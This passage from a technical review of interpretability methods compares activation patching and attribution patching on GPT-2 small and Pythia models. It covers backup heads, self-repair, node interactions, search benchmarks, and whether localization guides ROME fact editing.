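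A straight-line response rules out an abrupt switch, but not serial redundancy. Node *B* in the serial network above also responds in proportion, although it contributes nothing while *A* works. Showing opposition also requires evidence that the component works against the answer in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found this for some of their components, but others were inert.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for a backup by removing the circuit it had identified for animacy (whether something is alive) and searching the rest of the model again. It found no strong, compact replacement in any of four models, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

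### Proposed causes

Wang and colleagues suspected that this redundancy comes from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. A model trained this way performs better if some components can compensate for the loss of others. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it may still strengthen it. Nanda has the impression that models trained without dropout have less redundancy, but he cites no measurements.

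Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern that dropout cannot explain. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even without any intervention. The reversal grows with the previous layer's contribution, so ablating a layer should also weaken the correction that follows it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, may be exceptions because they use dropout. GPT-2 still has backup heads, so backup behaviour does not require this kind of correction either.

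Nanda suggests that components may compensate for each other because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. Features that share neurons interfere when they occur together, and a spare mechanism could limit the resulting errors. He calls this a wild guess, and none of these experiments tests it.

Normalisation is the best-understood mechanism of repair, but its share of the repair depends on the intervention. In the experiment above, it accounted for 14% of the repair in Pythia-410M and 18% in Pythia-12B. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. They replaced a neuron's value with its value on a matched prompt, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing an output usually does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures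 in MambaVision* (2026) also found compensation in an image model, and compared it with the response to disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to the ablated block's computation. The compensation depended on the block's content rather than the size of the disturbance, so rescaling alone cannot explain it.

Some self-repair is probably a side effect of useful behaviour. *Copy Suppression* (2023) showed that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers, lowers the logit of a word that earlier components predict if the word has already appeared in the text. This makes the model less overconfident. If an experimenter disables the name movers, the head has less to suppress, and this reduced suppression explains 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

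Rushing and Nanda also suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. However, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have replacements.

### What compensation does to both methods

Activation patching lets later components respond, so it measures a node's effect after compensation. That is the actual change in output, but it can greatly understate what the node does in the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three new names as the corruption and measured an effect of only 0.29 for name mover 9.9 by noising, compared with 2.58 by denoising.

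Whether later heads compensate for an earlier one also depends on what replaces its output. Nanda points out that a patch may preserve whatever signal keeps them from compensating. A name mover's output from another valid prompt still promotes a name, whereas replacing it with zeros removes that signal entirely.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit discovery because a few nodes matter far more than the rest, and one of these may still stand out after losing 70% of its measured effect. Circuit discovery may miss borderline nodes and nodes that other components replace almost completely.

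Attribution patching captures compensation only to the extent that it affects the slope at the starting point. Nanda counts the method's tendency to flag redundant heads as an advantage, but whether a node with a backup gets a high score depends on how the backup responds. In the table, *A* again falls from 3 to 0 and *B* rises from 0 to 2.7, but along different paths.

| How *B* responds as *A* falls | Measured effect of removing *A* | Attribution score |
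|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.9 for each unit *A* loses | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Stays at 0 until *A* has lost 1, then rises to 2.7 | −0.3 | −3 |
| Rises by 2 for each unit *A* loses, then levels off at 2.7 | −0.3 | +3 |

Attribution patching gives *A* a score equal to its direct effect, as Nanda hopes, only when the backup's response is delayed. If the response is proportional, as Ahmad and colleagues usually found, the gradient includes the compensation and *A* looks as unimportant as it does under activation patching. If the backup at first responds too strongly, *A* gets a high score with the wrong sign. Nanda concedes that the estimate may point in the wrong direction. In the parallel network, the output is at its maximum and the gradient is zero, so attribution patching misses both nodes.

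A wrong sign does little harm if the researcher ranks nodes by absolute value and only wants a list of candidates. The larger problem comes when the researcher checks that list with ordinary activation patching. They will measure an effect of −0.3 for *A* and may discard *A* as a false alarm. The high score helps only if the researcher then disables several nodes together or holds later ones fixed.

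*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different methods identify the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small. It measured the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603, attribution patching 0.650, and attribution patching with GradDrop 0.665. Nanda's advantage is therefore small here. Taking gradients after disabling the name movers scored 0.767, and the paper's own method, which compares the model before and after disabling them, scored 0.941. Both of these methods require knowing the name movers in advance.

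Rushing and Nanda recommend reducing compensation during the measurement by not replacing activations with zeros, freezing the normalisation factor, or patching only chosen paths out of a node. In the serial network, patching only the direct path from *A* to the output keeps *B* at 0 and gives the full effect of −3.

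## Effects that depend on the state of other components

On the indirect-object task, name mover 9.9 looks far less important when measured by noising than by denoising. Compensation by later heads may account for part of the gap, but a node's effect can also depend on components that do not compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this dependence, or interaction, is present in nearly every activation patching result on a transformer because of how its layers connect.

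### How interaction enters the measurement

A head's output *h* is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream. The rest of the sum, *r*, reaches later layers without passing through the head. It consists of what earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer add to the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call *r* the bypass, and every head and MLP has one.

Patching replaces the node's output *h* but leaves the rest of the residual stream, *r*, at its value in the run being patched. Later layers receive only the sum *r* + *h*. Because these layers contain softmaxes, activation functions and normalisation, the same replacement can have a different effect when *r* is clean than when it is corrupted. If everything after the node were linear, replacing *h* would change the metric by the same amount whatever *r* was.

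A single neuron can produce this. Suppose *r* and *h* are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is the output of a later neuron whose input is *r* + *h*. If the neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, the output is nonzero only when both terms are 1, so the neuron acts as an "and". If its output rises with the input but levels off at 1, either term alone is enough for the full output, so it acts as an "or".

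Let the first subscript of *Y* give the state of the node and the second the state of the rest of the model, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. With signs chosen so that helpful nodes have positive effects, the two measurements are

$$\text{noising effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}, \qquad \text{denoising effect} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}.$$

The interaction is the difference between the two, which takes four runs to measure:

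$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}.$$

For an "and", only the fully clean run gives 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. For an "or", only the fully corrupted run gives 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the two contributions add, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A positive interaction means the rest of the model, in its clean state, makes the node more useful, and a negative one means less useful.

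Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because the bypass stays at its corrupted value and only the node carries information from the clean prompt. On their account, noising measures this effect plus the interaction. The equation holds for any four numbers, and the premises about the residual stream explain why the interaction is rarely zero.

### Whose natural indirect effect

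The paper calls the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and cites Pearl for the term, which is confusing because Pearl defined the natural indirect effect with the treatment withheld. If the clean prompt is the treatment, his definition gives the denoising effect, which is the paper's *pure* effect. The paper's usage matches a convention that epidemiologists associate with Tyler VanderWeele. For example, *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* defines the natural indirect effect of smoking as the effect that wider venules (small veins) would have on stroke even without smoking, plus the extra effect they have only in smokers. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for this extra effect that is the same combination of four outcomes as above.

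*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, acknowledges the mismatch in a footnote. It adds that VanderWeele himself called the noising effect the total indirect effect in a 2013 paper.

Which effect counts as "pure" depends on which prompt is the reference, and that choice is only a convention. If the clean prompt is the reference, noising gives Pearl's natural indirect effect with the sign reversed, and denoising includes the interaction. Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's definition this way in 2020, keeping the original sentence and changing one component. It is therefore safer to say that noising measures a node's effect while the rest of the model is in its clean state, and denoising measures it while the rest is in its corrupted state.

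### When the interaction is large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the node's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of the metric, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either the node or the bypass is the same on both prompts, or if later layers respond to the two changes additively. Otherwise its size is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the largest curvature in the region.

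The main error of attribution patching, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, resembles the interaction term but has the node's own change, $\delta$, on both sides of $H$. Reducing this error brings the estimate closer to the noising or denoising effect, but the two effects still differ by the interaction.

The formula helps explain why noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts hardly differ, but quite differently on the indirect-object task with three new names. The two cases also differ in another way, because three new names remove the repetition that much of the circuit responds to, leaving some heads without their usual input in the corrupted run. The formula gives only an upper limit on the interaction, so prompts that differ a lot can still produce little of it.

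The table shows the effects of some heads in the known circuit, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt uses three new names. The 144 heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | 1 | +0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
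| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | 4 | +0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.361 | 142 | −0.359 | 141 | +0.002 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | +0.365 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | +1.214 | 1 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | 19 | +1.082 | 2 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | +0.544 | 5 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | 62 | +0.451 | 7 | +0.451 |

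Head 9.9 is the most helpful head in the model when measured by denoising, but its interaction with other components cancels almost nine-tenths of that effect when the rest of the model is clean. Head 9.6, another name mover, looks harmful when measured by noising, since replacing its output raises the logit difference by 0.473. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

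### Why the pure effect misses part of the circuit

Heads 8.6, 5.5, 3.0 and 4.11 all rank in the top seven by noising but have almost no effect by denoising, so the result for head 9.9 is not enough to conclude that denoising gives the better ranking.

In Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiment, restoring the signal about the repeated name cannot direct the name movers to "Mary" because the corrupted prompt does not contain her name. Like one input to an AND gate, the heads that carry this signal work only when other components are also in their clean state, so almost all of their effect comes from interaction.

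The known circuit has 26 heads. The 26 heads ranked highest by noising include 19 of them, and the 26 ranked highest by denoising include 14. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three (both negative name movers and backup head 11.2) are the three lowest-ranked heads by denoising. Running both directions and checking both ends of the ranking would therefore find every head in this circuit. But it would also pick out many heads outside the circuit, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar task would not know where to set the cutoff.

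Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise against trying to eliminate the interaction. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele, who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015) that statisticians often treat it as a nuisance, although it can carry clinical and biological information. In GPT-2 small, the sign of the interaction roughly matches each head's role. It is negative for the name movers and most of the heads that resemble them, and positive for heads that supply information to others.

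The sign of an interaction does not by itself identify the mechanism. The value of −2.281 for head 9.9 measures its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so the experimenter has to patch several nodes at once to find which components are responsible.

### Patching several nodes together

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising a set of nodes together is the sum of their individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. For a pair, the cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the two individual effects. Three nodes have four cross-interactions, one for each of the three pairs and one for the triple. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million, and patching one head at a time cannot measure any of them.

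Noising two components together can do more or less damage than their separate scores suggest. Noising induction head 5.5 lowers the logit difference by 1.082, and noising S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers it by 1.214. Noising both lowers it by 1.793, which is 0.503 less than the sum of the separate effects. Head 8.6 depends on what head 5.5 detects, so corrupting 5.5 already removes part of 8.6's contribution. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head showed a negative cross-interaction.

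On the greater-than task, two MLPs in GPT-2 small showed the opposite pattern. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other. An earlier study of this task described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. That study did not ablate the MLPs in pairs, so it could not have found this effect.

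The S-inhibition heads also have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers. Noising head 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.249, because the head suppresses the right name. With head 8.6 already noised, noising 10.7 raises it by only 0.619. We would expect this if head 10.7 suppresses whatever earlier heads predict, since the model predicts "Mary" less strongly without head 8.6.

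Interactions among nodes can make corrupting some of them more damaging than corrupting all of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the logit difference fell by 4.75 when they noised the 26 heads of the circuit, but by only 3.68 when they noised all 144 heads. With the circuit already corrupted, corrupting the other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.07, so in their clean state those heads were making the damage worse. A score that divides the effect of removing a circuit by the effect of removing every head would be 129% for this circuit.

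Testing every subset is practical only for small sets, because each added head doubles the number of subsets. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the indirect-object task, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. Testing all 26 heads would take more than 65,000 times as long. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 scored close to zero when patched alone (−0.05 and −0.02) but contributed substantially in pairs (+0.59 and +0.46).

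If the researcher already knows part of the circuit, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much a node's effect changes after the known nodes are ablated. This change is exactly the sum of every interaction between the node and the known set. With three name movers as the known set, it combines three pairs, three triples and one group of four, without measuring any of them separately. The paper also proves that some backups cannot be found from the intact model, because a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual effect there as a node that does nothing.

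### Two kinds of backup head

The eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small show how interacting with the whole model differs from interacting with a particular group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's noising effect, then its cross-interaction with the three name movers patched simultaneously. The sum of these two values is the head's effect once the name movers are corrupted.

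| Backup head | Interaction with the rest of the model | Noising effect, name movers clean | Noising effect, name movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.237 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| 11.9 | +0.015 | +0.045 | +0.111 |
| 9.7 | +0.181 | +0.336 | +0.364 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | +0.110 | +0.127 |
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
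| 10.10 | −0.368 | +0.113 | +0.098 |

The heads at the top become more useful when the name movers fail. Head 11.2 changes the most, from harmful to helpful. The effects of the heads at the bottom hardly change. Some of these, such as 10.10, closely resemble name movers and have a clearly negative interaction with the rest of the model, so they look like backups by that measure. But something other than the name movers apparently reduces their effect in the clean run.

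A head's interaction does not predict whether it will take over for a particular group. The two heads with interactions closest to zero, 11.2 and 11.9, respond to the loss of the name movers, but 10.10, which has the most negative interaction of the eight backups, does not. This result may depend on the patch, since activations from prompts with three new names could preserve the signal that keeps backups inactive. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* set the outputs of the name movers and the eight backups to zero together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

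### Ranking nodes by what they do in sets

*Slaying the Hydra* addresses the failure of single-node scores to capture these joint effects. When each group is noised as a whole, the backup name movers have a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers they stand in for (0.14). To correct this, the paper holds some later components at their clean values so that they cannot respond to the patch. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold, the effect of the name movers rises to 1.16 and that of the backups falls to 0.60.

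The paper turns this into a search method, JuntaLearner. It repeatedly draws sets of heads, noises each set, and adjusts each head's chance of being drawn so that more damaging sets become more likely. It begins with large sets, which can include both a head and its backups, and gradually shrinks them to separate the members. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, it was slower than patching every head.

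Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues scored the rankings on 15 combinations of models and tasks. One score measures how much performance a circuit retains when everything else is corrupted, and another measures how much performance the model loses when the circuit is corrupted. A third subtracts the damage that corrupting the circuit does to other tasks. With one setting per model, the method scored 0.59, 0.65 and 0.48, compared with 0.59, 0.64 and 0.47 for noising one head at a time. Choosing the best setting for each task and score raised the method's scores to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.54, but that selection favours the new method. Holding later heads at their clean values, the remedy that worked for the name movers, lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama and improved only the third in Qwen3.

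Joint effects clearly exist, but allowing for them has so far improved rankings only slightly. One reason may be that no single ranking can be best for every purpose, which Chen and colleagues prove for circuits made of logic gates. To preserve a behaviour, a circuit needs every input to each "and" gate but only one input to each "or" gate. If removing the circuit is meant to destroy the behaviour, the circuit needs only one input to each "and" gate but every input to each "or" gate.

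### Interactions that single-node patching cannot detect

Readers of a circuit diagram usually assume that a component's effect stays about the same when other components change. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, they expect the head to contribute about 0.5 even after something upstream has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask when single-node experiments can support that assumption.

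Their reasoning concerns the internal states that an experiment reaches. Let *a* and *b* be the outputs of two nodes, *A* and *B*, measured so that both are 0 on the clean prompt, and suppose that *B* copies *A*. Patching *A* moves *b* along with it, so it produces only states where *b* = *a*. Patching *B* leaves *A* clean, so it produces only states where *a* = 0. Now compare two possible rules for the metric:

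$$Y = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = a + b + a(b - a).$$

The extra term is zero whenever *b* = *a* or *a* = 0. Patching either node alone gives the same results under both rules, however many prompts the experimenter uses. If the experimenter sets *a* to 1 and holds *b* at 0, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how common such invisible terms are when each node depends on earlier ones through an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). They consider all polynomial rules of degree three or lower. With two nodes, this class has 10 dimensions and single-node patching determines 7 of them, leaving 30.0% undetermined. The undetermined share rises to 50.0% with three nodes and 71.4% with five.

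Which interactions are invisible depends on how the nodes are connected. When normalisation connects them, the simplest invisible polynomial has degree five instead of two. When a softmax or a gate connects them, no polynomial is exactly invisible, because patching *A* traces a curve that no polynomial equation describes. These proofs apply to idealised connections between single numbers. An interaction that is visible in principle may still be very hard to detect in practice.

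Kadu and colleagues measured how hard such interactions are to detect by recording the states that patching produced in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of 185 runs, patching both nodes at once would have made the interaction predicted to be hard to detect over ten times more visible, in mean square. They reanalysed data they had already inspected, and the figure describes only how well an experiment could detect an interaction, not whether the models contain one.

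### Does a name mover's effect carry over?

To look for an actual interaction, Kadu and colleagues propose a test with four runs. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the metric when the experimenter sets *A*'s output to *u* and *B*'s to *v*, with 0 standing for the clean output. The test computes

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).$$

This is zero when replacing *B*'s output has the same effect whether *A* is clean or changed. Ordinary patching never performs the first two runs, because it lets *B* recompute whenever *A* changes.

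Kadu and colleagues used S-inhibition heads as *A* and name movers as *B* in GPT-2 small. They analysed 31 combinations of a prompt and a pair of heads, with 256 joint settings for each. Across these combinations, the typical (root-mean-square) size of *T* had a median of 0.00709 logits, and a median of 2.62% when measured relative to the typical effect of replacing the name mover's output. The largest deviation in each combination had a median of 17.4%, so the name mover's effect mostly carried over, but less closely at some individual settings.

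The extra runs were necessary because a cubic polynomial fitted to the single-node results predicted *T* poorly. Kadu and colleagues found that its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same heads. S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and therefore what they write. Kadu and colleagues set the name mover's output directly, which blocks this effect, so their test covers only how the rest of the network combines the two outputs once both are fixed. Their test also changes one S-inhibition head while leaving most of the model clean, whereas the interaction of −2.281 for head 9.9 compares a clean context with an entirely corrupted one.

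The difference appears even in a linear network. Suppose *B* copies *A* and the metric equals *B*. Changing *A* alone, *B* alone or both together changes the metric by 1. The joint effect is 1 less than the sum of the separate effects, so the cross-interaction is −1. But *T* is 0, because *A* has no influence once *B* is fixed. In general, the cross-interaction of *A* and *B* differs from *T* (apart from the sign convention) by exactly the part of *A*'s effect that passes through *B*. *T* can therefore be small even when the nodes are strongly connected.

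Kadu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from eight templates, with two criteria registered in advance. The typical size of *T* had to be below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the range over which the name mover's output could move the metric. Both held in all eight templates. The criteria were fairly lenient, since the first limit was more than ten times the original result, and the range in the second was typically 6.5 times the name mover's typical effect.

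Another registered criterion required the S-inhibition heads to have a larger *T* than early heads with no known role in the task. Kadu and colleagues could not determine whether this held, because *T* was too close to numerical noise for most of the early heads. The registered rule required every criterion to pass, so they still describe their result as exploratory.

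## How often attribution patching misses important nodes

Attribution patching can miss an important node because of saturation or cancellation. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how often this happens, using four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each node's noising effect as the truth and compared how much computation different methods need to find the nodes with the largest effects.

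### Counting forward passes

In the test, a hypothetical researcher ranks all nodes by estimated effect and then measures their true effects one at a time from the top, a step called verification. A method's score is the total number of forward passes (lower is better) used for estimation and verification until the researcher has measured all of the *K* nodes with the largest true effects.

Suppose the estimates take 4 passes and place the three nodes with the largest effects at ranks 1, 3 and 500. Finding the top node then takes 5 passes in total, finding the top two takes 7, and finding all three takes 504. The false positive at rank 2 adds one pass, while the false negative at rank 500 adds almost 500, so false negatives matter far more.

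A perfect ranking would need exactly *K* passes to find *K* nodes. For each value of *K*, Kramár and colleagues divide the number of passes a method needs by *K*. They then summarise the method in one number by taking the geometric mean of these ratios, each weighted by 1/*K*. With this weighting, the first ten nodes count about as much as the next ninety.

The tests covered attention nodes and neurons separately. At every token position, each head has four nodes (its query, key, value and output) and each neuron has one. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so a 15-token prompt has 86,400 attention nodes. The metric was the negative log probability of the right answer.

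| Setting | Clean prompts | Corrupted prompts | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factual pair | Country of Barcelona | Country of Beijing | Neurons |
| One indirect-object pair | Michael and Jessica go to the bar, and Michael gives the drink | Ashley gives the drink | Attention |
| One random pair | A passage of ordinary text | An unrelated passage | Both, separately |
| 120 indirect-object pairs | Two of six names | A third name as the giver | Attention |
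| 100 article pairs | Objects that take "a", such as "boat" | Objects that take "an", such as "apple" | Neurons |

### Searching with sets of nodes

The simplest alternative to attribution patching is to patch every node in random order. On average, this reaches any given node after half the runs needed to patch them all. For many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues used a better version, which repeatedly patches each remaining node on one more pair and then fully measures the nodes with the largest average effects so far.

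The other three alternatives patch many nodes at once, on the assumption that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each node alone.

Subsampling builds a random set by including each node with a small probability *p*, patches the whole set, and repeats this many times. A node's estimated effect is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that do not, so every run gives some information about every node.

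The blocks method divides the nodes into fixed random blocks, patches each block, and then measures individual nodes, starting with the block that had the largest effect. With 60 nodes per block, the 86,400 attention nodes form 1,440 blocks, and measuring every node in a block takes another 60 runs. Hierarchical search avoids choosing a single block size by repeatedly splitting large blocks into three smaller ones. If only one of the 86,400 nodes had any effect, about 31 runs would find it. In a real model, a block can look unimportant because its nodes have opposite effects that cancel.

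Interactions between nodes violate the assumption that effects add. Kramár and colleagues prove that if nodes interact only in pairs, the expected error of subsampling is *p* times the sum of the node's interactions with all the others. As *p* rises, the estimate moves from the noising effect towards the denoising effect, provided that patching all the nodes reproduces the corrupted run. For name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, which has a noising effect of 0.294 and a denoising effect of 2.575, the pairwise model gives an estimate of 0.36 at *p* = 0.03 and 1.43 at *p* = 0.5. Kramár and colleagues set *p* to 0.01 and 0.03 because larger values consistently did worse in early trials.

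### Results by setting

Attribution patching found the nodes with the largest effects using far less computation than any rival method, even though the comparison favoured the rivals. Kramár and colleagues chose the block sizes and other settings that minimised each rival's computation on this same measure, while attribution patching has no settings to tune.

On the factual pair and the single indirect-object pair, they also relaxed the requirement from finding all of the top *K* nodes to finding 90% of them. This showed that only a small minority of the important nodes were hard to find. A few important nodes ranked far too low can account for most of the computation in a complete search.

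Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the random pair, whose two passages are unrelated. This is tentative evidence that the method can work without a clearly defined circuit or a closely matched corrupted prompt.

Kramár and colleagues use the name AtP\* for attribution patching with both the query–key correction and GradDrop. The query–key correction improved the search for attention nodes, both on single prompt pairs and across many pairs. GradDrop adds a fixed amount of computation at the start, so it can worsen the summary score even when it finds a node that the other versions miss. Kramár and colleagues recommend both corrections for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend the query–key correction for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

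### Putting a limit on what the search missed

In the benchmark, Kramár and colleagues knew the true effects because they had measured them. A researcher with a new task does not, and so cannot tell when to stop verifying. They therefore propose a diagnostic that puts an upper limit on the effect of any node left out:

1. Rank the nodes with attribution patching and set aside the top ones for verification. Kramár and colleagues set aside 1,024.
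2. Draw a random set from the remaining nodes, patch the whole set on a randomly chosen prompt pair, and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
3. For each remaining node, compute the average effect $\bar{i}_+$ of the sets that contain it and the average $\bar{i}_-$ of the sets that do not.
4. Choose a threshold θ and test, for each node, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ in size. The test statistic is

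$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}},$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of each group of effects and *m* is the number of sets in it. A large *t* is evidence that the node's effect is smaller than θ.

5. Convert each *t* to a p-value and take the largest. If it is below 0.01, the researcher can conclude with 99% confidence that no remaining node has an effect of θ or more.
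6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 to find the smallest θ that passes. This is the upper limit.

For example, suppose the node that is hardest to rule out has averages that differ by 0.10, and the denominator is 0.05. With many samples, the 99% limit is about 0.10 + 2.33 × 0.05 = 0.22. Four times as many samples would halve the denominator and, if the difference stayed the same, lower the limit to 0.16. Testing thousands of nodes does not weaken the conclusion, because every node has to pass, and a node with an effect above θ is no more likely to pass than if it were the only one tested.

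Kramár and colleagues show two examples for Pythia-12B. On a single prompt pair, attribution patching had missed a node with a fairly large effect, and the limit settled at the size of that effect reasonably early. Over many pairs, attribution patching missed no node with a large effect, and the limit kept falling as they added samples. The diagnostic is relatively quick over many pairs because each random set needs only one prompt pair, while verifying 1,024 nodes on all 120 indirect-object pairs takes 122,880 runs.

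The test assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed and that the effects of nodes add. The distributions looked suitable on inspection, though Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the data, may be more reliable. Interactions between nodes are harder to deal with. A random set with *p* = 0.03 contains both nodes of a given pair only about once in 1,100 draws, so the diagnostic gives almost no information about the joint effect of two nodes that back each other up. That effect could be large even when the test puts a low limit on individual effects.

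Averaging over prompts can also hide nodes that matter on individual prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that responded to only one name. If a node changes the metric by 2 on one of 120 prompt pairs and has no effect on the others, its average effect is 0.017. If it raises the metric by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Both nodes count as unimportant in the benchmark, and a limit on the average effect does not rule them out. Finding such nodes requires looking at prompt pairs individually.

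### Tests on other model families

The benchmark covers one model family and only small nodes. It tests whether attribution patching ranks the nodes with the largest effects first, not whether it estimates the sizes of those effects correctly. Kramár and colleagues also did not check whether the top-ranked nodes match circuits that researchers had worked out by hand.

Later studies cover other model families with different measures, and do not repeat the comparison with blocks and hierarchical search. Zhang and Wang ranked attention heads by attribution score and by measured effect, and compared the two rankings. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of heads the rankings put in the same order, ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on about 68% and 86% of pairs, respectively. Some of the disagreement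 probably concerns heads with tiny effects, whose order hardly matters.

How well attribution patching identifies the most important heads depends on the task. In GPT-2 small, its top 20 heads for the indirect-object task included 95% of the 20 most important ones. The missing head must be 4.11, which a researcher would find by verifying 27 heads instead of 20. On the greater-than task, its top five included only 70.1% of the five most important heads. The five-step curvature correction raised this to 83.2%.

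Finding the nodes with the largest effects takes much less verification than estimating every node's effect accurately. In Gemma-2-9B, a few hundred measurements per layer were enough to find nearly all of the top ten neurons. Zhang and colleagues calculated that reducing a layer's total error to 1% of the total effect would require measuring the 32 top-ranked neurons for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for the indirect-object task and 5,664 for factual recall.

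The worst results in other families come from larger nodes, such as the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large in *RelP* and the layers of one robot-control model in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. The benchmark left such nodes out, so these results don't contradict it, but they limit how far its good results extend.

### Whether the located layer is the best one to edit

One reason to locate a behaviour is to change it. ROME, an editing method developed by Meng and colleagues, replaces a fact by modifying one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They chose the layer using causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

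*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing with noise on windows of five MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

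At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing or anything else to explain. But the conclusion does not depend on these percentages. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage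 points. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

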